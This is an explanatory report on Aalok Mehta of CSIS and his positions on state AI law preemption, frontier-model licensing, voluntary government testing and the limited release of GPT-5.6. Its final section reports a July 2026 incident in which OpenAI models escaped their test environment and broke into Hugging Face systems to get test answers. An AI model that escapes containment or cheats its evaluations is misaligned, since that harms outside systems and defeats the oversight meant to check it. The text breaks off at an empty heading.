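# Aalok Mehta's work and views on AI policy

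## Mehta's career and his role at CSIS

Aalok Mehta is a specialist in US technology policy. Since November 2025 he has directed the Wadhwani AI Center, a research program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington, D.C. He came to CSIS from Google, and before that he ran US policy for OpenAI. Earlier he worked on technology in the White House, in Congress and at the Federal Communications Commission. At CSIS he writes and speaks mostly about whether the US government should override state AI laws, how closely it should check the most capable AI systems, and how it should deal with China on AI.

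A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws often define it by how much computation its developer used to train it. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model. It goes further than testing, since a government can test a model before release without having the power to block it. An export control requires government permission to send a technology abroad or give foreign nationals access to it.

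Mehta's views carry weight in Washington partly because of his post at CSIS. According to CSIS's web page for the program, *Wadhwani AI Center*, its staff testify before Congress, brief officials of both parties in private and publish reports. Journalists also often seek his comments. Between May and September 2026 he appeared on NPR, Bloomberg and Fox's LiveNOW, and the *Los Angeles Times* and CNBC cited him, on subjects including the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic and President Trump's plan to appoint an "AI czar". However, the web page is a think tank's description of its own reach, and press appearances are a poor guide to what officials do with the advice. His career is better evidence of his standing, since few people who comment on AI law have worked for a regulator, the White House budget office, a congressional spending committee and two of the leading AI developers.

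### Journalism, government and industry

Mehta earned his first degree, in biochemistry, from Rice University. According to his CSIS biography, he worked as a technology journalist in Washington for outlets including *National Geographic* and the *Washington Post* before he went into public policy.

Mehta's government jobs covered technology in general, and AI was one of several subjects he worked on. At the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications and radio spectrum, he advised senior officials on wireless and competition issues. At the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, and the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House, he handled broadband, 5G networks, autonomous vehicles and AI. He was also a senior appropriations staffer in the House of Representatives, where he worked on the annual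 bills that fund federal agencies and covered technology, cybersecurity and financial regulators. That experience is relevant to any proposal for government testing of AI models, because an agency's budget and staff limit how many models it can examine.

He then joined OpenAI, where he led US policy during the launches of DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and ChatGPT. Eisenhower Fellowships, which sends mid-career leaders abroad to study, published the fullest contemporary account of the job in *2023 Eisenhower Fellows* (2023), a set of short profiles. It gives his title as "Lead, U.S. Public Policy" and his duties as relations with the federal government and civil society organizations. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the time, but ChatGPT had passed 100 million users within a few months of its November 2022 release, so the company had to explain itself to lawmakers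 whose constituents were already using its product.

Mehta's fellowship focused on jobs. Eisenhower Fellowships (2023) announced on June 21, 2023, that an executive of the company that made ChatGPT would visit India and Sweden to learn how their job-security and training programs had prepared workers for AI. According to CSIS, Mehta made both trips and studied social safety net programs that can help manage job shifts caused by technology. The fellowship is the clearest sign from before he joined CSIS of a question he chose himself, since applicants to such programs propose their own projects rather than taking on an employer's portfolio.

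After OpenAI, he was a senior adviser at SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit, and then went to Google. CSIS (2025) gave his Google title as "Responsible AI Policy Lead" when it announced his appointment. Accounts that call him the head of Google's US AI policy are wrong. His job was to direct policy development and analysis on AI governance, testing, evaluation and legislation worldwide. Of his earlier jobs, this one was closest to what he writes about now, since his daily work included companies' tests of their own models and what governments should require of those tests.

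Mehta also holds an MA, a master's in public policy and a PhD from the University of Southern California. His dissertation was on great power competition between the United States and China in AI. He had therefore studied that rivalry before he joined a center already known for its work on the subject, though his choice of topic doesn't show which policy toward China he prefers.

### What counts as Mehta's own view

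Mehta has spoken for many institutions, so his own views are easy to confuse with theirs. In 2023, Eisenhower Fellowships wrote that he was engaging with lawmakers on behalf of OpenAI "as the company seeks regulation" to set rules for a powerful and possibly dangerous technology. That describes OpenAI's position, in the fellowship's words. Mehta's job was to represent that position, which doesn't show whether he agreed with all of it or only some. The same is true of whatever Google told legislators while he worked there, and of his government posts, where staff carry out the policy of whoever is in office.

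Evidence of Mehta's views is better from his time at CSIS, where he publishes under his own name, but it still varies in strength. The best guide is the commentary he signs alone, such as his December 2025 piece on state AI laws and his August 2026 piece on AI agents that escaped their test environment. *The State of AI Global Governance* (September 2026), which he wrote with Christopher Collins, presents a joint view, and either of them may have compromised on a point to reach an agreed text. Pieces that CSIS published under the collective name "CSIS Scholars", such as the September 2026 commentary on the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, are weaker evidence still. On the podcast he hosts, Mehta often explains a bill or an executive order, which doesn't mean that he endorses it.

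Much of the Center's work is by other people. For example, its fellow Kateryna Bondar writes on Russian drones and military AI, and those reports are evidence of Bondar's views rather than Mehta's.

Another question is whether Mehta judges his former employers fairly, since he worked for both OpenAI and Google and now writes about rules that would bind them. The experience gives him knowledge that most outside analysts lack, but it could also incline him toward the industry's view. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) is some evidence against that bias. It deals with a cyber incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and CSIS summarized it as finding "deep flaws" in both frontier labs' security practices and government oversight of the labs. A writer protecting a former employer would be unlikely to choose that subject. This is only one case, though, and a better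 check is to examine how much each of his proposals would burden the companies.

### The Wadhwani AI Center under Gregory Allen

The center was two and a half years old when Mehta took it over. CSIS (2023) announced it on April 3, 2023, as the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had built software and AI companies and sat on CSIS's board of trustees. It was meant to help policymakers understand fast-changing technologies and their effects on US national security. Wadhwani's own concern was rivalry with China. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that he said at the launch, "China is ahead of us in the use of AI."

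Its first director was Gregory C. Allen, who had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for bringing AI into the armed forces. Before that, he had worked for the rocket company Blue Origin. CSIS hired him in April 2022 to run a smaller AI Governance Project (CSIS, 2022), a year before the Wadhwani money came.

Allen became best known for his work on export controls. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker biography for a semiconductor trade show, lists his 2022 report *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* and a 2024 report on the effects of export controls by the US and its allies, and quotes *The Economist* as placing them "very much at the center" of US policymaking. That is a strong claim, and the biography is meant to promote him. It also credits both reports to Allen's time as the Center's founding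 director, although the first came out before the Center existed. Still, Allen testified to Congress several times on AI and the chip supply chain, and under him the Center clearly specialized in chips, China and defense.

On June 21, 2023, less than three months after the Center opened, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, used CSIS to present SAFE Innovation, his plan for AI legislation. Later the Center held an event on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office. Because of such events, Mehta inherited an audience in both parties. In its first months, CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page also carried more technical work, including a brief on the semiconductor supply chain in the Indo-Pacific and a commentary on what the G7 countries had agreed about AI.

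The Center has had close ties to industry from the start. Its launch conference included messages from Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, and a panel with a Google policy lead (CSIS, *Launch Conference*). Smith and Sweet also co-chair the CSIS AI Council, a group of 17 business and other leaders that CSIS set up in October 2022 to work on international cooperation over AI rules (CSIS 2022). The Center's program manager is the Council's contact, and the Center's staff say they talk regularly with leading AI companies.

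The founding money came from someone in the AI business, the Council's leaders run companies that sell AI products and services, and the director has worked for two AI developers. These ties don't show that a donor or a company has shaped a particular paper, and think tanks have to talk to AI developers to learn what they are doing. But the ties are relevant when a CSIS text recommends rules for the industry, especially where the argument depends on what companies can reasonably bear.

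### The handover and the new agenda

Allen was still director in January 2025, when he explained a new Biden administration rule on the Center's podcast (CSIS, *AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Mehta became director on November 4, 2025. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser and kept hosting *The AI Policy Podcast* through the winter, with episodes on the AI summit in New Delhi, the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic and Trump's national framework for AI legislation. On April 16, 2026, he announced that he was leaving CSIS and introduced Mehta as the new host. Allen now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research, which studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies.

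Mehta first hosted CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* on May 28, 2026, according to the podcast's feed. For almost seven months before that, he directed the Center while Allen hosted the podcast, its best-known program. The podcast's analysis of preemption or chip sales to China in early 2026 was therefore usually Allen's rather than Mehta's.

Mehta's first episode covered Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had just postponed. Two weeks later, he discussed the order, which had been signed on June 2, a draft federal AI law from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and proposals for the government to buy shares in AI companies. The program has continued to cover current news. In October 2026, he and Nicole Errera, who appears with him on many episodes, discussed a series of AI cyber incidents and a draft safety bill from Anthropic.

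When CSIS appointed him it also set out what the Center would work on under his leadership, in three parts:

- innovation and competition across the whole "AI stack", which runs from data centers through frontier models to the applications that people use
- the economic effects of AI, including support for workers who have to change jobs, and better public understanding of the technology
- responsible governance of AI while competition between countries intensifies

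The first and third parts continue Allen's work, with more emphasis on domestic rules. The second is newer and matches the subject of Mehta's fellowship. In the announcement, Mehta mentioned national interests, innovation and benefits that "reach all Americans" together. He did not indicate which should give way when they conflict, though he could hardly have done so in a statement issued on the day of his appointment.

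So far the published work has leaned heavily toward governance and geopolitics. It has also touched on workers. On June 4, 2026, Mehta interviewed Arun Gupta, who heads a foundation that helps young technologists move between business and government, partly about how AI is changing the prospects of people starting their careers. But the Center's featured work in the autumn of 2026 was about containment failures, the US-China summit, global governance, drones and local opposition to data centers. Mehta had signaled his priorities by December 12, 2025, less than six weeks into the job, when he published a commentary under his name alone arguing that the federal push against state AI laws would weaken US technology leadership.

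## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

President Trump signed the order that Mehta criticized on December 11, 2025, one day before the commentary appeared. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration believes hold back innovation. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose federal money under the order, including broadband grants. The order called for a national AI law but set no date for one. The administration said it would not seek to override state laws on children's safety, data centers and a few other subjects.

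Mehta objected mainly to acting against state laws before a federal standard was in place. In *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, published by CSIS, he called preemption "a worthwhile goal" and said that a moratorium is not. Under the kind of preemption he supports, Congress passes a national standard that replaces state laws on the same subject. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set time without requiring anything to replace them. Mehta treated the executive order as similar to a moratorium because it put pressure on the states immediately and left the federal standard for later. The order was not itself a moratorium, since a president cannot cancel a state law and the task force would have to win in court.

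Congress had already rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law. A later attempt to add a provision against such laws to the annual defense bill also failed.

### Public opinion and the use of AI

Mehta's first argument was that the order went against what Americans want. He cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of US adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted the government to prioritize developing AI as fast as possible. He added that more than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, a much larger share than before ChatGPT.

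These figures show strong support for rules, but the question as Mehta reports it does not mention the states. Someone who wants safety rules might be content with a federal law that replaces California's. The survey is therefore evidence against a moratorium, which could leave no rules at all, but not evidence for or against preemption that comes with a federal standard. It is also easy to accept slower development in a survey, where respondents give up nothing by doing so.

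Mehta then connected public opinion to competition with China. He argued that Americans distrust AI and the technology industry and do not want to repeat the mistakes of the social media era. If the federal government attacks state rules before it has its own, in his view, people will trust AI even less and adopt it more slowly, while China is investing heavily in adoption and getting promising results. He used this reasoning again in a 2026 study with Laura Caroli, a former senior fellow at the Center. They argued that a national law built on state rules would increase trust in US technology abroad.

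The surveys support only the claim that Americans are worried. Mehta gave no evidence that overriding state laws would worry them more, and he could hardly have had any, since he was writing one day after the order. He also asserted, without evidence, that distrust slows adoption. But public concern about AI grew while ChatGPT spread, and people kept using social media long after they began to distrust the companies behind it.

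The argument is more plausible for hospitals, banks and government agencies. They have to answer to patients, customers or voters when a system fails, so they may wait for clear rules before buying one. Comparing how quickly such organizations adopt AI in states with and without AI laws would help test this, though rules can also slow adoption by adding costs. Until someone makes that comparison, the link from trust to adoption is the weakest part of Mehta's case. He does not really need it, however, because if most people want safety rules, that is a reason to have them whether or not they increase AI use.

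### Whether state laws already burden developers

The administration's main argument for overriding state AI laws was that they fragment regulation. In November 2025, Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Mehta accepted much of this argument. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and more than 100 became law. He expected real problems in the coming years and compared them to those caused by privacy and data breach laws, where differences between states impose heavy compliance costs, especially on small businesses and startups.

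He replied that the urgency was false. He saw little evidence that state laws were significantly affecting the pace of AI development, and he pointed out that many of them deal with substantiated harms. He thought fragmentation would get worse without a federal standard but did not need an immediate response.

Mehta was probably right about the evidence, but there had been little time for any to accumulate. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect the following month, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The lack of measured harm from laws not yet in effect is weak evidence of how much harm they will do.

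The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it developed a lasting national framework. Mehta had already argued in his commentary that the states have good reason to doubt that a federal replacement would arrive on time, because the United States has been working on a comprehensive privacy law for more than 20 years.

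The privacy example also counts against Mehta. If Congress can fail to act for 20 years, waiting for a federal standard could mean living with the patchwork of state laws indefinitely, and he agrees that a patchwork is costly. The disagreement is about whether too many rules or too few would be worse in the meantime. For frontier models, too many rules looks like the smaller problem, because the main duties in California and New York fall on companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which can afford lawyers. The worry about startups applies more to the many other state laws, such as those on deepfakes or on the use of AI in housing and lending decisions.

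### States as laboratories

Mehta also argued that AI is hard to regulate well and that the federal government should learn from states that are trying. He quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country."

That condition is hard to meet for frontier models. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training affects customers in Texas. The Cato Institute similarly argues that AI is almost always a matter of interstate commerce and therefore "an inherently federal issue." The objection is much weaker for laws about how AI is used. If Illinois restricts how landlords screen tenants with AI, the effects stay mostly in Illinois.

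Mehta's last reason was credibility abroad. US companies also face inconsistent rules in other countries, and he argued that the United States cannot credibly ask for a common approach without a positive plan of its own, backed by legislation. He did not name a negotiation that had failed for this reason, and his later study with Caroli contains a partial counterexample. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was not legislation, but its computing threshold became a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, so a clear policy can evidently influence other governments without a statute. Trump later revoked the order, however, and a statute would have been harder to undo.

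### What the state laws have in common

*Toward a Federal Framework* (Caroli and Mehta, 2026) compares nine sets of AI rules and proposals to help Congress learn from the states' experiments. Six are state bills: California's SB 53 and failed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, Michigan HB 4668 and Massachusetts S. 2630. The other three are a proposal for legislation from Anthropic, the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which details how developers can comply with the AI Act.

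They found four duties in all nine. A developer must write a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks its models may pose and how it will handle them, and publish it, though it may remove sensitive details. It must also assess its models' risks and take measures to reduce them. Most of the nine also require security against model theft and protect employees who report dangers.

This agreement is useful to anyone drafting a federal law, but it is narrower than a count of nine makes it seem. Caroli and Mehta explain that many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in several of the processes, and that later state bills borrowed from earlier ones. Two of the nine are commitments or proposals from industry. The comparison also covers only rules for frontier models, so it cannot show that states agree about the rest of the 1,000 bills, which cause much of the concern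 about a patchwork.

The bills also became milder as they advanced. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. New York legislators dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models, and California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. Caroli and Mehta attribute much of this to industry opposition. The state experiments therefore show which rules can pass, but not yet which ones make models safer.

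State law has changed since the study, which covers events through June 2026, and one of the study's dates is wrong. Caroli and Mehta write that SB 53 would apply from January 2027, but it has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audit requirement begins in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Michigan's and Massachusetts's proposals were still bills when Caroli and Mehta wrote.

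| State law | In effect | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 15 days | Required every year from 2028 |

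The three frontier laws largely overlap for now, though some have stricter requirements. A developer could comply with all three by hiring an auditor and reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent threat to life, as California and Illinois require.

### Which developers, models and harms the rules cover

Caroli and Mehta found much less agreement on scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. Illinois regulates outside evaluators as well as developers, and SB 1047 would have covered companies that rent out computing power.

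The thresholds for models differ even more. They are usually set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is a common measure of a model's scale. Suppose that a company with annual revenue of $200 million trains a model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's strictest tier starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company would have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, and its duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million. The company is below both thresholds, and higher revenue alone would not bring it under the California law because the model would still be too small.

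Caroli and Mehta used figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many models this affects. In May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Caroli and Mehta conclude that SB 53 would in practice cover only the three above 10²⁶. That count is probably too low, because the law applies to the computation a developer actually used, while Epoch's list depends on outside estimates. Epoch's top group had no Anthropic model, although Caroli and Mehta describe Anthropic's Mythos as powerful enough to change the administration's thinking.

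A fixed threshold can also miss small models that turn out to be dangerous. The EU's AI Office can place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the top tier if it believes the model poses a systemic risk. California considered a weaker version of this power and dropped it. Caroli and Mehta recommend that US lawmakers reconsider it.

The US bills focus on catastrophic harms, which most define as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model. The EU adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A federal law that used only the four shared duties would therefore leave the most contested questions for Congress to settle.

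### Whether the shared duties are enough

Caroli and Mehta doubt that the four duties would prevent a catastrophe. They call the duties the "minimum common denominator" that the parties would accept, and they cite poor results from companies that already follow similar practices voluntarily. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-scoring company 34 percent.

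These ratings come from groups that campaign for or work on AI safety, and a low score for a company's practices does not measure how likely its models are to cause harm. Still, the ratings are a good reason to doubt that publishing a framework makes a company safe, since a developer can publish a weak plan and follow it.

Making the duties compulsory would only partly help. Caroli and Mehta cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's warning that skilled attackers can often get around current safeguards. They also note that the shared duties do not include holding back a model that is too dangerous. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, but no authority could have forced it to, and another company might have released the model. Caroli and Mehta expect the case for a legal duty of restraint to grow stronger. This goes further than Mehta's December commentary, which called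 for federal legislation but not for such a duty.

### The federal bills since March 2026

The White House sent Congress its own outline for a national AI law on March 20, 2026. Morgan Lewis explained in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) that the outline urged Congress to override burdensome state laws but did not itself change the law. An article in Just Security objected that the proposal relies on terms such as "undue burden", which have no settled meaning in preemption law. If Congress adopted that wording, judges would have to decide which state laws it overrides.

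The first detailed bipartisan attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have turned the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Caroli and Mehta called the draft perhaps the clearest sign yet of convergence. It combined a federal standard and preemption in one bill, as Mehta had asked for in December, but he and Caroli did not urge Congress to pass it in their study. LawAI, a legal research group, judged it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

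Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption over the next seven weeks and introduced the result on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of laws the bill targets. States would keep their laws on how people use AI, on the protection of minors and on their own purchases, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

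In one respect, the bill is stricter than the California law it would replace. Both start at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model in the example above would still not be covered. But suppose the same company, with its $200 million in revenue, trained a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP after spending $1.5 billion on AI development. It would be too small for SB 53's safety framework duty, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit, because the federal test is revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in development spending.

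The FRONTIER Act is weaker in other respects. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that the sponsors left out the June draft's whistleblower protections. The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the coverage thresholds by rule, but the sponsors' summary does not mention the powers Caroli and Mehta had suggested, to lower the thresholds or to designate a dangerous smaller model. Mehta's position has a difficulty here, because he values states for trying new rules and preemption would end much of that experimentation in the areas it covers. A time limit like the three years in the June draft would make Congress revisit the question, but the summary does not mention one.

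To avoid this problem, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked Senate leaders on September 16 for a law setting a federal minimum that states may exceed. It would guarantee basic protection everywhere and let states keep experimenting, but it would do little about fragmentation, the reason Mehta supports preemption.

The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that Cruz said any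 committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for another bipartisan AI safety bill. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, so California's law remained in force and developers were preparing for New York's and Illinois's to take effect in January.

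## How government should check advanced models

With no federal AI law in place, the executive branch decided in 2026 how closely to check frontier models. Mehta criticized its voluntary approach as too weak, but he doubted that licensing alone would be enough.

### Licensing

Anthropic's Mythos model brought licensing back into the debate. When the company restricted the model in April, it said Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, then said such models should reach the public "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States.

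OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called for licensing in 2023, according to the think tank AEI. Mehta was leading US policy for the company that year. His own position in 2026 was more qualified. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Licensing Comes Full Circle* (2026), which summarizes the commentary CSIS published on May 18, he argued that the government could not simply adapt existing regulation to AI. He said it would need rules designed for a technology that keeps changing, with rigorous testing before release and strong oversight and enforcement afterward.

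Suppose a licensing office tests a model in March, finds that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack alone, and approves it. In June the developer gives the model new tools and lets it work for days without supervision. The March test no longer reflects the product people are using, so the office would need the power to retest it and, if necessary, restrict it. The FDA also monitors medicines after approving them and can withdraw them. Hassett's comparison therefore supports oversight after release too, although he spoke only about proof before release.

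Restricting a model after release works only while the developer controls it. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep copies that nobody can recall, so the check before release matters most for these open models. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also pointed out that open models can't be recalled, but warned that FDA-style licensing could go too far.

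AEI objected that AI models are not drugs. A drug treats particular conditions, so a trial can measure how well it works and how often it causes harm. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, too many for any trial to cover. If officials took Hassett's standard literally, they could never approve a model. A workable license would have to test for a few named dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. AEI also worried about the cost to startups, but a high computing threshold would exempt most of them.

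Another objection is that an approval regime makes technical decisions political. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that officials would probably use such a regime to punish companies they dislike, and that the risk is especially high for AI because people use AI to create expressive content. There is no accepted standard for when to hold a model back, so a company would struggle to prove that officials had treated it unfairly.

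This objection is strongest when officials have wide discretion and the rules are secret. Congress could reduce the danger by publishing the criteria, giving the decision to a technical agency and letting companies appeal to a court. Anthropic's draft bill, which Mehta discussed on his podcast in October, would limit officials further by letting the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but such a risk is hard to prove for a model that hardly anyone has used yet.

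### The June executive order

In an executive order signed on June 2, Trump chose voluntary testing instead of licensing. Three days later, CSIS published *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, in which Mehta and Lauryn Williams, deputy director of CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, wrote that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate the booming AI industry."

Under the order, developers may give the federal government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days. The White House had planned a signing ceremony with technology executives for May 21 but canceled it at the last minute, after executives objected and Trump and his advisers had concerns. Mehta and Williams thought the shorter period was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials who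 feared that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China.

The order also told national security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to determine which models the framework covers. Reddy explained in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies.

A separate part of the order asked the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. This could be useful if AI finds vulnerabilities faster than software makers can fix them.

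Mehta and Williams questioned who would carry out the order. Much of the government's cyber expertise is in the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the National Cyber Director, but the order gave them only consulting roles in the clearinghouse. It also gave Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, a role in designating the models that the framework covers. Mehta and Williams thought this put political expertise ahead of technical expertise. Their concern is similar to Cato's objection to licensing.

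Mehta and Williams mainly argued that the order might not change how developers deal with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models for national security risks before release. They thought the order mostly extended this practice to more agencies. Mehta had made the same argument on Bloomberg on the day of the signing, in an interview that CSIS lists as "Trump AI Order Replicates Existing AI Efforts." He and Williams still called the order a tentative step in the right direction. They wanted the administration to consider actual regulation, partly because they thought public distrust would hold back the use of AI.

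### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The administration soon went well beyond testing models. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview and said the government had requested this, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the federal government vetted the organizations that received the model.

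Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought these events showed that the order wasn't voluntary. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the order had established "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Reddy also concluded that the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models.

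Mehta and Williams were right about the text of the order, but their prediction about its effects did not hold up. Within a month, the government was influencing who could use a new model. It is unclear whether the order caused this. The action against Anthropic used export controls, a separate legal power, and OpenAI described its preview as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. Companies had also limited releases before the order, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Cyber, but in June the government asked for the limits and vetted the recipients. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI had reason to expect that refusing such a request could lead to a formal restriction.

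The restriction on GPT-5.6 was brief. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a wide release by July 10 after negotiations with the government. Altman called the process "very productive" and said there were things to improve next time. Stratfor had warned that such limits could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals. A delay of about two weeks is weak evidence for that warning, although an unpredictable process may burden companies even when each delay is short.

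The rules behind these decisions are still mostly secret. The administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In this respect, the voluntary system is worse than a licensing law, which would define who needs a license and could give a rejected company a right of appeal. The executive branch also lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before release, according to a Lawfare podcast with Ball. Mehta's case for regulation is therefore stronger after GPT-5.6, even though his prediction about the order was poor.

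Any of these systems would need a capable testing agency. Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, the version of his essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. The rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. If so, the CAISI agreements that Mehta and Williams relied on may have involved less testing than they assumed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended that CAISI have a budget of at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials.

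### The July 2026 containment failure

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected and stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, were taking a test of cyber skills and broke in to get the answers.

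This was a containment failure, meaning an AI agent reached systems outside the environment it was meant to stay in. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents within weeks.

Requiring a license for release would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI was using the models internally. The June order does not cover internal use either. The government had negotiated over the release of GPT-5.6 that summer, but deciding who may buy a model does not ensure that its developer tests it safely.

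Mehta published his response, *Out of Bounds*, on August 24. According to a summary of his commentary by the Global Observatory at the Universidad de las Américas Puebla, in Mexico, he recommends enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing, and stronger requirements for evaluating models. The summary does not specify what the standards would contain or who would enforce them.

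The same day, he moderated a panel that the Wadhwani AI Center held with LawAI. The panelists were Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's director of US policy; and Matt Pearl, who directs CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program.

#### Containment standards

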